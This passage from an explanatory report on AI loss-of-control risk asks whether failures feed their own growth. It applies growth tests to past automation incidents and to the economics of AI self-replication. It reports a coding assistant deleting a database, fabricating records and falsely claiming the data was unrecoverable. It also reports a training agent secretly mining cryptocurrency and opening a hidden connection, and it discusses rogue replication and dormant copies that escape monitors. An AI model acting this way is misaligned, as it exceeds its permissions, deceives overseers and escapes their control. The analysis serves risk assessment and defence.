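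Harm can also grow without the AI, as in the earlier example of the released pathogen. Similarly, an AI system could start a bank run by posting a false report that a bank is insolvent. Some customers would withdraw their money, and the sight of them queuing would alarm others, but the AI would gain nothing from the panic. In both cases, it helps to apply the tests once to the AI system and once to whatever is spreading. The second set of answers shows where to intervene, for example by isolating patients or guaranteeing deposits. The AI's own control would compound if it bet against the bank's shares and used the profits to spread rumours about the next bank.

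A dormant copy of an AI system on a forgotten server passes the independence test, because it would survive the shutdown of the original. It has not grown, but a month without growth is little evidence of how fast it would grow once active. If it waits a year and then doubles every week, there will be about 1,000 copies ten weeks after it starts, the same as if it had never waited. While dormant, it may also be harder to find, because it does nothing a monitor would notice. The correct verdict on loop and net growth is "unknown". Investigators can narrow it down by finding out what the copy has access to and what would activate it.

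The fourth case is imitation. Suppose a trade magazine describes how the purchasing agent's budget grew, and people at other companies set up their own agents to exploit the same rule. The number of cases rises, and stopping the first agent does not affect the others. But the first agent gains nothing from its imitators, so its control does not compound. The method spreads, and the remedy is to change the budget rule everywhere. The answer would be different if the agents pooled their money or worked towards a common goal, because their holdings would then act as a single stock. The verdict depends on where the investigator draws the boundary of the system, so the investigator should state that boundary along with the verdict.

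### What to do while the evidence is thin

Most evidence about growth arrives late, and a dormant copy is an extreme example. *Microbial Primer*, an introduction to epidemic growth, illustrates the delay with an Olympic swimming pool in which the water starts as one drop and doubles every ten seconds. The pool overflows after six minutes, but a minute earlier it is only about 1.5% full.

Several of the tests can still help because they do not require a growth curve. In the second month, the purchasing agent spends $129,600 if the finance department cuts 10% and $120,000 if it cuts 25%, a difference that ordinary variation in orders could hide. But anyone who reads the budget rule, the finance department's instructions and a few invoices can work out the growth rate in the first week. Although real AI incidents seldom come with such a clear rule, one documented case of a system using a stolen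 password to obtain another password is better evidence of a loop than a short series of rising totals.

When some answers are missing, the decision depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Castro and colleagues fitted models to Spanish COVID-19 data from before the April 2020 peak and estimated only a 26% chance that a peak would occur. They consider Spain's decision to tighten its lockdown on 30 March justified given such an uncertain forecast. But treating every unknown answer as a "yes" would make almost any incident count as compounding, which would be a mistake. Freezing the purchasing agent's budget for a few months causes little disruption, is easy to reverse, and also tests for a loop. Shutting down all purchasing would need stronger evidence.

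### Control-engineering analysis

Engineers in industries such as aviation and nuclear power analyse loss of control using STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), which the MIT professor Nancy Leveson set out in her book *Engineering a Safer World*. STAMP treats accidents as failures to keep a system within safe limits, which can happen even when every component works as designed.

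The matching method is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) applies to advanced AI. Analysts first list the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could cause them. They then map who controls what, work out how each control action could become unsafe, and trace the possible causes.

A control action can be unsafe in four ways, as the finance department's cut shows. The department may fail to make the cut. It may make a cut that isn't needed, so that employees run short and buy supplies on cards that nobody monitors. It may cut a year too late. Or it may stop cutting after one good month. Barrett and colleagues expect the same mistake with AI, since people may take a period without accidents as proof that the safeguards were unnecessary.

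In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) applied STPA and two related methods to a coding agent inside a typical leading AI company, reconstructed from public documents. In one scenario, the safety team orders a shutdown only after the agent has done harm, because the approval procedure is slow or the alert was stuck in a queue. They also found that the published documents name someone with the authority to expand an AI system's deployment but nobody with the authority to reduce it.

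Unlike the six tests, findings like these explain why a removal rate is low and how to raise it. But STPA alone does not distinguish failures that grow from those that don't. Carlucci and colleagues chose not to rank their hazards because there is too little public data on frequency and consequences. Barrett and colleagues left out systems that improve themselves, interactions among several AI agents, and effects between separate systems, which is where much of the compounding would occur.

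Carlucci and colleagues identified one feedback cycle, using a method that examines how ordinary variation in people's work adds up. The agent writes code, the company merges it, and the agent reads the merged code as background for its next task. Over months, the tests and documentation that reviewers rely on come to reflect the agent's judgements, including any systematic errors, which makes those errors harder to correct. This would be a loop if the weaker checks let through more of the agent's code, which then weakened the checks further. Carlucci and colleagues have not confirmed that the cycle occurs in practice.

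An essay that borrows the title of Leveson's book, *Engineering a Safer World*, connects her approach to growth more directly by arguing that AI, unlike most technology, can act back on every level of the hierarchy that is supposed to control it, for instance by influencing regulators or tampering with logs. A copy running elsewhere is also outside the channels a company uses to observe its systems. In the first days of an incident, the six tests are quicker to apply than STPA. If they point to growth, STPA can help find the failing controls.

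### Warning indicators

Intelligence agencies use a Cold War method called indications and warning, in which analysts decide in advance which developments would signal an attack, then watch for them. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly adapted the method to AI in *AI Loss of Control Risk* (2026), written for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. They propose seven indicators: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preserving behaviour, unauthorised resource acquisition, goal misgeneralisation (competently pursuing an unintended goal) and gradual drift in a model's behaviour.

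Of the seven indicators, unauthorised resource acquisition comes closest to the gain test. The signs that Tkeshelashvili and colleagues list for it, such as unexpected network connections and unusual requests for permissions, are also evidence of gain. Self-preserving behaviour is relevant to independence, and deception can weaken correction. The drift category includes systems that improve themselves, which would be a loop. None of the indicators measures net growth or a ceiling.

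The scheme also has warning levels from 0 to 5, which depend on how widespread the behaviour is, how many indicators occur together and how much harm has resulted. Level 3, for example, can apply when sporadic behaviour becomes more frequent, but incidents also become more frequent when a company sells a faulty system to more customers. At level 5, corrective measures no longer work, so anyone who waited for that level to identify a compounding failure would be too late to correct it.

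A failure can show several indicators and still be bounded. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe a coding assistant that deleted a live database in 2025, despite repeated instructions to change nothing. It then created more than 4,000 fake user records and falsely claimed that nobody could restore the data, which delayed the recovery. The researchers see signs of deception, self-preservation and scheming, and the presence of three indicators in one case is one of the criteria for level 4. But the assistant gained nothing it could use to get more, so the failure did not compound.

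The purchasing agent is the opposite case. It deceives nobody and does not resist shutdown, and the company's own rules authorise every increase in its budget. It would probably trigger none of the seven indicators, even while its budget doubled every nine months.

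## Which past automation failures fed their own growth?

Automated systems failed expensively long before AI agents existed, and regulators, auditors and researchers documented some of these failures well enough to apply the six tests. This section applies them to a stockbroker's order router, a security update, an accounting system, a market crash and two computer worms. The crash and the worms fed their own growth, and only one of the worms stopped while many targets were still in reach.

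### Two large losses without a loop

Knight Capital, a stockbroker that handled about a tenth of the trading in US-listed shares, lost more than $460 million after a 45-minute software failure on 1 August 2012. According to *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, the failure came from code that Knight had stopped using nine years earlier.

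Knight's router took in customers' orders and sent each one to the exchanges in smaller pieces until it had traded the full amount. The old code did the same job, but in 2005 Knight moved the counter that stopped it when an order was complete and did not retest the code. In July 2012, Knight installed new code that reused the old code's on-switch, but a technician missed one of the eight servers, which still had the old code. When customers' orders arrived with the switch set, that server kept sending out pieces of each order regardless of how much it had already traded.

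Knight's router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades, about 19,000 per order. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and had sold another $3.15 billion of shares it would have to buy back.

The router had built up an enormous position on paper, but it had gained nothing it could use. How fast it sent orders did not depend on how much Knight held, so there was no feedback loop. The eventual loss averaged about $10 million per minute, and stopping the failure ten minutes earlier would have saved roughly $100 million.

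The failure sped up when Knight's staff tried to fix it. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which activated the old code on those servers too. The mistaken repair caused this growth, and nothing the router had gained contributed to it.

The failure partly hindered its own correction. Knight's main monitoring tool lagged when trading was heavy, so the flood of orders made the problem harder to see. Because the failure had no loop feeding its growth, however, this lag could only prolong the loss. Knight had also missed an earlier chance to catch the problem. From about 8:01 that morning, its systems sent staff 97 emails mentioning the old code, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and staff generally did not read such messages.

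A low automatic limit on positions would have helped more than a faster response from staff. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares collected, but had not connected it to anything that could stop orders. At their average rate of growth, the positions would have passed $2 million in about a second. If losses were proportional to the positions, an automatic stop at that point would have cut the loss to around $140,000.

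The CrowdStrike failure of 19 July 2024 was much wider. An update to the company's security software crashed millions of Windows computers (The Hacker News, 2024). According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the crash occurred because the software on each computer supplied 20 pieces of information to compare with patterns of suspicious activity that had 21 fields. Earlier updates accepted any value in the last field, so the software never needed to read it. The July update was the first to require a particular value there, so the software tried to read a 21st item that did not exist. Because the software ran in the core of the operating system, this error crashed the whole computer.

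CrowdStrike's servers distributed every copy of the faulty update. Crashed computers did not pass the fault to others, so its reproduction number was zero. CrowdStrike told customers in *Technical Details* that the faulty file posed no danger to machines that were still working. By the evening of 29 July, the number of Windows machines connected to CrowdStrike was about 99% of what it had been before the update. That number normally varies by about 1% from week to week, so the recovery was close to complete.

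CrowdStrike had sent the update without a staged rollout, which it added afterwards. Staging works very well against a one-off failure. If the first stage reaches 1% of machines and the company stops there, the damage is 99% smaller. Staging would do much less against a failure that spreads by itself. One of the worms described below doubled every 8.5 seconds, so starting it on 99% fewer machines would have delayed it by less than a minute.

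### Did denial at the Post Office act as a loop?

The British Post Office used an accounting system called Horizon, supplied by Fujitsu, in its branches. Errors in Horizon made it look as though money was missing, and the Post Office held the subpostmasters, the self-employed people who ran many of the branches, responsible. About 1,000 of them faced wrongful prosecution, according to The Independent's *The Post Office scandal in numbers*. The first volume of the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's final report, published in July 2025, found that the scandal may have led to more than 13 suicides, as Morning Star's *Post Office Horizon scandal* (2025) reported.

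The Horizon software itself had no growth loop. A false shortfall in one branch gave it no money or access, and did not cause an error in another branch. The harm built up because the errors continued and the people who could have put things right did not. A total of 1,000 prosecutions over two decades averages about one a week, but it does not show whether the rate was steady.

A feedback loop within the Post Office itself is harder to rule out. Williams concluded that a number of senior people there knew that the older version of Horizon had bugs but "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate". This denial could have reinforced itself in two ways. Prosecutors could cite past convictions as evidence that Horizon's figures were sound, which would make the next conviction easier to win. Each conviction would also make the truth harder to admit, because an admission would call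 all the earlier convictions into question.

If convictions made further convictions easier, they would raise the gain rate, and the number of new cases each year could grow. If they only made the Post Office more reluctant to admit its mistake, they would lower the removal rate. Errors would go uncorrected for longer, but a fault that produced one wrongful case a week would still produce one a week. Slower correction is enough to explain a failure that lasts for decades.

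To tell whether past convictions led to new prosecutions, an investigator would need the number of prosecutions each year, the number of branches using Horizon, and records of why the Post Office pursued each case. If new cases rose with past convictions after allowing for the number of branches, that would point to a loop. Williams chose to publish the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's volume on the human impact and compensation first. The Inquiry's *Post Office Horizon Inquiry Volume 1 Rapid Read* (2025) lists the prosecution strategy, what executives knew and the institutional culture as separate themes, and the Inquiry had not published its findings on them by July 2026.

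In the Post Office's *We apologise unreservedly*, chair Nigel Railton calls the scandal "not one event" and attributes it to choices that many people made over two decades. This shows that the failure persisted, which is compatible with both a steady failure and one that fed its own growth. On present evidence, Horizon was a steady failure that denial made very hard to correct. If a loop did exist, the growth was in the Post Office's record of successful prosecutions rather than in Horizon itself, and the number of people running branches would have limited it.

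### Selling that caused more selling

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the main US share indices fell by 5–6% within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. The SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures markets, investigated this "Flash Crash" together. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) includes an edited summary of their report.

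The regulators' account starts at 2:32 p.m., when a group of mutual funds began to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The E-Mini is a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The group used a program that set its pace at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume and ignored the price. The program finished selling in about 20 minutes. In an earlier large sale, the group combined manual trading with programs that took price and time into account, and selling the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours.

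A rule based on volume works if high volume means many buyers, which was not the case that afternoon. High-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell rapidly while holding little, bought many of the first contracts and soon began reselling them, largely to one another. In one 14-second stretch they traded more than 27,000 contracts while adding only about 200 to their combined holdings. The group's program responded to the extra volume by selling faster. Marron (2010), in *Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash*, identified this response as the feedback behind the crash.

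A simplified calculation shows when such a rule feeds its own growth. Suppose that each contract the program sells leads to k contracts of trading in the next minute, counting the sale itself. The program then sells another 0.09k contracts because of that trading, so

R = 0.09k

If each contract goes straight to a buyer who keeps it, k is 1 and R is 0.09. If traders resell the contracts to each other so often that k is more than about 11, R is above 1 and the selling accelerates.

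In another loop, the falling price led buyers to withdraw, so each sale pushed the price down further. By 2:45 p.m., the standing offers to buy E-Minis had shrunk to about $58 million, less than 1% of their level that morning. The price fell by about 3% in the four minutes from 2:41, then by another 1.7% in just 15 seconds, about nine times as fast. The answer to the correction test is therefore clearly yes, because the fall was driving away the buyers who could have ended it.

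At 2:45:28, the exchange's software stopped E-Mini trading for five seconds. Duffy (2010), who testified to the US Senate for the exchange's owner, CME Group, said the price was 1056.75 when trading resumed and rose to 1097 over the next three minutes. CME Group (2010) said the pause gave traders time to enter, change or cancel orders.

The five-second pause was long for programs that trade within milliseconds. While it lasted, nobody could trade contracts back and forth, and the price could not fall further and scare off buyers. Anyone who thought the price was too low could place an order without worrying that the market would drop again before it arrived. The regulators thought that prices had been moving too fast for some buyers to keep up, and the pause gave those buyers time to catch up.

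The original seller's program had sold about 35,000 contracts by 2:45 and kept selling until about 2:51. It must therefore have sold the remaining 40,000 in around six minutes, more than twice as fast as before, while the price was rising. The pause broke the loop by bringing back enough buyers to absorb even this faster selling.

That also makes the sale alone an unlikely explanation for the crash. Several market participants told Euromoney's *Securities trading* that the mutual fund's sale was not the cause. *The Flash Crash*, a study of detailed trading records, found that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash and had traded in the same way on the three previous trading days. These findings are compatible with a feedback loop, in which trading rules that were harmless on 5 May could reinforce one another on 6 May because buyers were scarcer.

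Another kind of pause made matters worse for individual shares. When prices fell sharply, many trading firms' systems paused automatically so that staff could check for faulty data or unknown disasters. Firms that would normally have been buying had stopped, but sell orders kept arriving, including automatic orders that small investors had set up to sell if prices fell. Some shares traded at a cent and others at $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m. at prices at least 60% away from the 2:40 level.

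A pause can therefore stop a loop or feed it, depending on who stops trading. The exchange's pause stopped buyers and sellers alike, while each firm's own pause removed a buyer from a market that was still falling. After the crash, the SEC worked with the exchanges on a pause that would apply to everyone. The rule stops trading in a share across all US markets for five minutes if its price has moved by 10% in the previous five minutes (CNNMoney, *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'*, 2010).

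Most individual shares had returned to sensible prices by about 3:00 p.m., even though the fall never triggered the existing market-wide halts. Buyers returned once they had checked their systems, which suggests the selling was self-limiting. Nobody knows how far the E-Mini would have fallen without its five-second pause. No program came out of the crash with a growing stock of money or access, so the harm fed its own growth without any system gaining control.

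### A worm that ran out of room

A computer worm copies itself from one machine to the next without human help, so each machine it infects adds to the number it controls and can spread it further. The worm Slammer, also called Sapphire, appeared shortly before 05:30 UTC on 25 January 2003. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) estimates that the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds, plus or minus one second, in the first minute. Within ten minutes, the worm had infected more than 90% of the machines it could infect. The paper estimates that it infected at least 75,000 machines in total.

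The way Slammer worked explains most of its speed. Each infected machine sent copies to random internet addresses, at an average of about 4,000 a second early on. If 75,000 of the roughly 4.3 billion possible IPv4 addresses belonged to vulnerable machines, about one copy in 57,000 would reach a target. Each infected machine would then infect another about every 14 seconds, and because the new machines also spread the worm, the total would double about every 10 seconds. The measured doubling time is a little shorter, perhaps because there were more than 75,000 vulnerable machines. A researcher who read the worm's code and counted the vulnerable machines could have estimated the growth rate without data on its spread.

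Almost nobody removed copies in the first few minutes. At the measured rate, a machine that stayed infected for an hour would have infected nearly 300 others if the targets had not run out.

Slammer could send copies quickly because the whole worm fitted into a single 404-byte message that did not need a reply. Code Red, a worm from 2001, had to wait for a reply from each address it tried. Its doubling time was about 37 minutes, some 260 times as long as Slammer's, yet it infected more than 359,000 machines, nearly five times as many.

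The supply of vulnerable machines set the lasting limit on the Slammer worm's growth. These machines all ran certain Microsoft database software without a security fix that the company had released the year before. As more of them became infected, more of the worm's messages went to machines that already had it, so growth slowed roughly as the logistic equation predicts.

The worm also ran short of network capacity before it ran out of targets. Paxson (2004) explained on a mailing list for network operators that one infected machine could often fill its whole internet connection, so infecting a neighbour on the same connection added nothing to the worm's output. Because of this congestion, total output levelled off after three minutes at about 55 million messages a second, less than a fifth of the roughly 300 million it would have reached if all 75,000 machines had kept up the early average.

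The same congestion caused most of the damage, because Slammer had no instructions to destroy or steal anything. *Slammer Worm Dissection* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) lists cancelled flights, failures in part of Bank of America's cash machine network, and failed data-entry terminals at an emergency call centre in Bellevue, Washington.

Network operators reacted quickly by ordinary standards. Within an hour, many had started to block the worm's messages, which were easy to recognise and used a channel that little important traffic needed. This relieved the congestion but did not limit the spread, because nearly every vulnerable machine was already infected. An hour was more than 400 times as long as Slammer initially took to double. Moore and colleagues concluded that defences against worms this fast have to be automatic.

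Slammer passes the tests for gain, loop, net growth and independence. Its growth was self-limiting and ended only because it had a low ceiling, not because of anything defenders did that morning. Installing the security fix on more machines beforehand would have lowered that ceiling. Moore and colleagues expected that the effects would have been far more severe if the worm had attacked more common software.

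They also pointed out that a more sophisticated worm could have stopped sending messages after it had infected everything it could, leaving dormant copies on more than 75,000 machines. Without the disruptive congestion that revealed the actual worm, identifying such an attack would probably have taken hours or days, and many of the infected machines might never have been found.

### A worm that one web address stopped

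WannaCry, which spread on 12 May 2017, locked the files on each computer it infected and demanded a ransom. It affected more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries, according to the UK National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017). The attack disrupted at least 80 of the 236 trusts that run hospitals and other services in England's National Health Service (NHS). The NHS counted 6,912 cancelled appointments and estimated that the total was above 19,000.

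WannaCry spread by finding more computers with the same unpatched weakness in Windows. This required no money, so the ransom was not part of the loop that drove its growth. As far as the health department and the police knew, no NHS organisation paid the ransom.

A feature of its own code stopped WannaCry. Each new copy first tried to contact a particular web address, and locked files and spread only if it got no reply. The address was unused until the evening of 12 May, when a security researcher brought it into use. From then on, a copy that could reach the address did no further harm. Lusher (2017) names the researcher as Marcus Hutchins in *Health Department told to 'get its act together' after NHS hack report*.

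The NHS figures show the effect. The worm locked 34 trusts out of some of their devices, and 29 of these trusts were in two regions that it hit early in the day. Another 21 trusts had machines that contacted the address but stayed usable. Some had probably caught the worm after the switch was on, but others may have contacted the address as part of their own security checks.

The switch lowered the gain rate in the growth equation instead of raising the removal rate. One web address could therefore stop 200,000 copies as easily as 20, whereas a team with a fixed capacity to delete copies would have found the larger number harder to handle. The infected machines still needed repair, but people could do that afterwards, at their own speed.

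WannaCry also shows how the independence test can mislead. Its copies passed the test because they ran on separate machines in many countries, and switching off the first infected computer would not have stopped them. But they all relied on a single address, and whoever controlled it could stop most of them at once. An investigator applying the test should therefore look for anything that all the copies depend on, as well as for the copies themselves.

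A hidden dependency like this is a poor basis for planning. The NHS did not know about the switch when the attack began, and an organisation that blocked the suspicious address as a precaution would have disabled its own protection. Someone could also have released a version of the worm without the check. Staff worked through the weekend to prevent a new wave of infections when offices reopened on Monday.

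The worm also weakened the response. Many local organisations could not email the national bodies because the worm had infected them or because they had shut down their email as a precaution, so staff used telephones and WhatsApp. Of the 80 disrupted trusts, 46 were not infected, and some of these had switched off their own systems because central advice had not reached them in time. The NHS had a response plan but had never rehearsed it locally, so it was unclear at first who was in charge.

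NHS organisations could have limited WannaCry's spread in advance. NHS Digital, the service's technology agency, had told them in March and April to install the security fix that would have protected them, and simple firewall changes would have kept the worm out even without the fix. But the agency had no power to make them act. It had inspected security at 88 trusts before the attack, and none had passed. WannaCry could therefore still have spread further when the kill switch stopped it, which makes it the clearest compounding failure of the six.

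### The cases compared

| Case | Gain | Loop | Net growth | Independence | Ceiling | Correction weakened | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight Capital | Nothing usable | No | No | No | Knight's capital | Slightly | Steady |
| CrowdStrike | None | No | No | No | Windows machines that got the update | No | One-off |
| Horizon | None for the software | None in the software, unproven in the institution | Unknown | Convictions outlast the software | People running branches | Yes, by denial | Steady, on present evidence |
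| Flash Crash (the selling) | More volume, but no program gained control | Yes | Yes, for minutes | Partly | Unknown for the E-Mini | Yes | Self-limiting |
| Slammer | Infected machines | Yes | Yes | Yes | At least 75,000 machines | Little sign of it | Self-limiting |
| WannaCry | Infected machines | Yes | Yes, until the switch | Partly, because of the shared address | Unrepaired machines, not reached | Partly | Compounding until the switch |

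Size, speed and persistence would have been misleading signs of whether these failures fed their own growth. The CrowdStrike update affected far more computers than either worm, but none of them passed it on. Knight built up billions of dollars of unwanted positions in under an hour without a feedback loop, while Code Red, which had one, took 37 minutes to double and reached more machines than Slammer. Horizon caused harm for years with no proven growth, while the selling in the Flash Crash grew and died away within minutes. In the three cases with a loop, the failure produced what it needed to continue. Machines infected by the worms infected others, and in the Flash Crash, trading and falling prices led to more selling.

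These cases do not show how common such loops are. This section includes them because they differ from one another and were documented in detail, which usually happens only after great harm. The documents also focus on harm and its causes, so they would leave out a system that gained money or access unnoticed without hurting anyone.

The Flash Crash is the only one of these cases that shows a failure can feed its own growth without malicious software. Regulators traced it to ordinary trading programs, none of which was meant to cause a crash. The two worms also fed their own growth, but people designed them to spread. Knight's router, the CrowdStrike update and Horizon failed by accident, without feeding their own growth.

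None of the six systems sought resources or adapted to its defenders. Slammer's author made mistakes in the code that picked random addresses, so each copy cycled through a limited list and never tried the rest of the internet. WannaCry's copies kept checking the web address even after that check began to stop them. A system that could recognise and fix such weaknesses would have been harder to stop, so these limits may not apply to AI-driven worms or to agents like those that broke out in 2026.

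## Can an AI system pay for its own growth?

Slammer and WannaCry grew by breaking into other people's machines. An AI agent might also grow by paying for machines. It would earn or steal money, rent computing power, run more copies of itself, and use the income from those copies to rent more.

METR, an organisation that tests the abilities of AI systems, defined "autonomous replication and adaptation" in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023) to include making money and using it to obtain more computing power. An agent can meet this definition without being able to escape from its developer, because someone else might leak or steal the model's weights, the numbers a computer needs to run it. Past versions of OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety policies listed autonomous replication as an ability that required safeguards, according to *Language Models Can Autonomously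 Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026).

Cryptocurrency could make it easier for an AI system to pay for its own growth, because the system can hold it without a bank account. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (2025) argues that cryptocurrency is so easy to exchange for goods and services that being able to acquire it is almost the same as being able to acquire resources.

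### The break-even condition

Suppose each instance brings in y dollars a day and costs c dollars a day to run. Starting another instance costs s dollars, and the agent loses that investment when someone removes the instance. If the agent spends its whole surplus on new instances, each existing one pays for (y − c)/s new ones a day. The number of instances grows if this gain rate is higher than the removal rate m, which means that

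y > c + ms

The last term is the expected loss per day, and the reproduction number R is (y − c)/(ms).

*Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites a running cost of about $1 an hour for one AI system, or $24 a day. If a new instance costs $100 to set up (an assumed figure) and defenders remove 10% of instances a day, replacing losses adds an expected $10 a day per instance, so each instance must earn $34 a day to keep the total steady. An agent that earns $30 a day per instance can cover its running costs, but it cannot replace instances as fast as it loses them.

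At $44 a day, R is 2 and the number of instances doubles about every seven days, as with the escaped agent in the earlier example. If defenders remove 25% of instances a day instead, the break-even income rises to $49, R falls to 0.8, and the same agent dies out.

Cheaper computing would help the agent. At a running cost of $12 a day, $44 would be enough for growth even with 25% removal. But the agent's customers could rent cheaper AI too, so they would probably pay less for its work. Stolen computing power helps more reliably because it reduces the running cost to zero, so the agent needs to earn only enough to cover its expected losses. However, the owner of the machines has a strong reason to find the agent.

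The Rogue Replication Timeline is a variation on the scenario *AI 2027* in which there are about 100,000 rogue AI instances by November 2026, 70% of them focused on making money. At $24 a day each, running all 100,000 would cost about $880 million a year.

### The self-sovereign agent proposal

Qu and colleagues, from the National University of Singapore and UC Berkeley, use the term "self-sovereign agent" for an AI system that pays for its own operation and needs no continuing human involvement. They describe such agents to warn about them, and consider them possible in the near term. Their path from today's agents to self-sovereign ones has four levels.

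| Level | What the agent can do | What it takes to stop it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Carry out long tasks with resources from a human sponsor | Ending the program or cancelling its access |
| 2 | Earn enough to cover its own costs | Shutting it down at its host, however much money it has |
| 3 | Set up new instances on other machines | Removing instances faster than it adds them |
| 4 | Also change its own strategies, tools and code | The same, while the agent adapts to the defences |

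An agent reaches level 2 when its expected income covers its costs for running the model, tools, cloud services, transaction fees and failed attempts. It reaches level 3 when it adds instances faster than others take them down. Qu and colleagues treat these as separate conditions, but they are linked for an agent that funds itself, because its surplus limits how many instances it can add. If such an agent only just reaches level 2, it has no surplus and cannot grow.

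Growth also depends on who holds the money. New instances might have independent wallets, share one with the developer, or keep their own while passing part of their surplus to the developer. In the example with an income of $44 and 10% removal, a developer who took half the surplus would cut R from 2 to 1, just enough to stop growth. A shared wallet would also let the developer cut off every instance at once, much as one web address stopped most copies of WannaCry. Qu and colleagues expect the first arrangements to be ones that pay the developer. Independent wallets would be harder to interfere with, but they would earn the developer nothing.

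Many of the things an AI system would need to pay for its own growth already exist. Some companies accept cryptocurrency for access to AI models or for cloud computing, and new payment systems let software authorise purchases. Whether agents can earn enough is less certain. In the March 2026 version of their paper, Qu and colleagues wrote that benchmark results showed agents could cover their operating costs on a range of tasks. The April version instead reports "limited evidence" that agents can support themselves over long periods in realistic conditions.

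On the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark of freelance projects, leading agents in 2025 completed as few as 2.5% of the projects to an acceptable standard. At that rate, each success has to pay for 40 attempts. If an attempt costs $10, the agent must earn $400 per accepted project to break even. Raising the success rate to 25% would cut this to $40, so an agent could go from heavy losses to profit without any change in prices.

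### What autonomous agents have earned

*OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026) describes the longest published test. The researchers gave six agents $600 each and no task except to keep themselves going. The agents could use the internet and payment services, and people helped by creating accounts and repairing faults. All six ran out of money before they earned enough to continue, so from 9 May the researchers paid for their upkeep with an allowance of $15 a day.

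On day 85, a stranger paid $5 for a book of essays by sami, one of the agents. Masumori and colleagues count this as the first income any agent earned outside a task from the researchers. The $5 would cover eight hours of the allowance.

Until late April, the agents' software included a default instruction not to pursue self-preservation, replication or resource acquisition, so the first few weeks were not a fair test of what they could earn. Removing the instruction made the agents much more active on their own initiative, but their earnings remained negligible. Masumori and colleagues attribute this both to the agents, which were poor at finding useful work for themselves, and to the internet, which offers them few ways to earn.

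Sami's own blog gives different figures. *79 Days, $2,370 Spent, $50 Earned*, which the agent wrote as samiopenlife, reports one $50 contract for building a bot and no other income. The spending figure is exactly 79 times a daily budget of $30, so it looks like an estimate rather than a record of payments. The blog also says that one writing platform banned sami's account, another suspended it, and a marketplace for AI agents rejected all of sami's bids.

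A shorter test had a similar result. According to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026), Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.7 was given $5,000, four days of internet access and instructions to make as much money as possible. It made no money in any of four runs. Four days is very little time to start a business, but the $5,000 would have covered more than six months of running costs at $24 a day.

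Some agents have brought in money, though what they achieved is easy to overstate:

- **Charity.** Four agents raised about $2,000 in 30 days, working about two hours a day, as AI Digest's *Season 1 Recap* describes. That is roughly $8 per agent per hour, well above a running cost of $1. But people were giving to a charity, and the agents could not spend the money on themselves.
- **Blogging.** Qu and colleagues cite a developer's report of an agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. This is about $29 a day, which would cover a running cost of $24 but fall short of the $34 needed for growth in the earlier example.
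- **Shopkeeping.** Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs had a Claude model run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop lost money at first, partly because employees talked the agent into selling metal cubes far too cheaply. With newer models and better tools it became profitable, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence*.
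- **Cryptocurrency.** Truth Terminal, a chatbot with a social media account and a cryptocurrency wallet, became a millionaire on paper, according to a BBC article that Qu and colleagues cite. They point out that most agents of this kind depend on a single source of income, usually the launch of a novelty currency.

The shop is the best evidence that an agent can run a business at a profit. But Anthropic supplied the premises and a building full of customers. The profit would support growth only if it also covered the cost of the model and the agent could spend it on more computing power. Truth Terminal's fortune shows that an agent can end up with a lot of money without a repeatable way to earn it. In none of these cases did an agent use its profits to add instances that then made a profit themselves.

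### An agent that mined cryptocurrency during training

*Let It Flow* (2025), a technical report from a team affiliated with Alibaba, describes an agent that took computing power without being told to. The team was training a model called ROME by reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour scores well. Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged suspicious traffic from the training servers, including attempts to reach internal systems and signs of cryptocurrency mining.

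The team first suspected an outside attacker or a faulty setting. When they compared the times of the alerts with the training records, they found that the flagged traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was running code. The agent had used some of the training processors to mine cryptocurrency, and in one case had opened a hidden connection to an outside computer. It had not been instructed to do these things and did not need to do them to complete its tasks.

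The agent gained the use of processors that the team was paying for. Mining on someone else's machines costs the miner nothing to run, so even a tiny income would have been profit. But the team did not report how much the agent mined, and described no purchase, new instances or later gain that the proceeds made possible. The incident therefore meets the gain test, at least briefly, but there is no evidence of a loop.

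Similar alerts recurred at irregular intervals over several training runs. Training is a simpler explanation for this repetition than growth, since it keeps restarting the agent on new tasks and may reward the habits that led to the behaviour. Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* reported that the team responded by tightening restrictions and changing the training.

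The case shows that an agent can start to acquire resources without a person telling it to. OpenLife could not show this because its agents had to cover their own costs to survive. The case is much weaker evidence that an agent would know how to use the proceeds.

### Unauthorised deployments inside AI companies

An agent inside an AI company might not need to earn anything, because it works next to some of the world's largest stocks of computing power. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, examined whether agents could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents that run on their own without people's knowledge or permission. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how they used and monitored those models.

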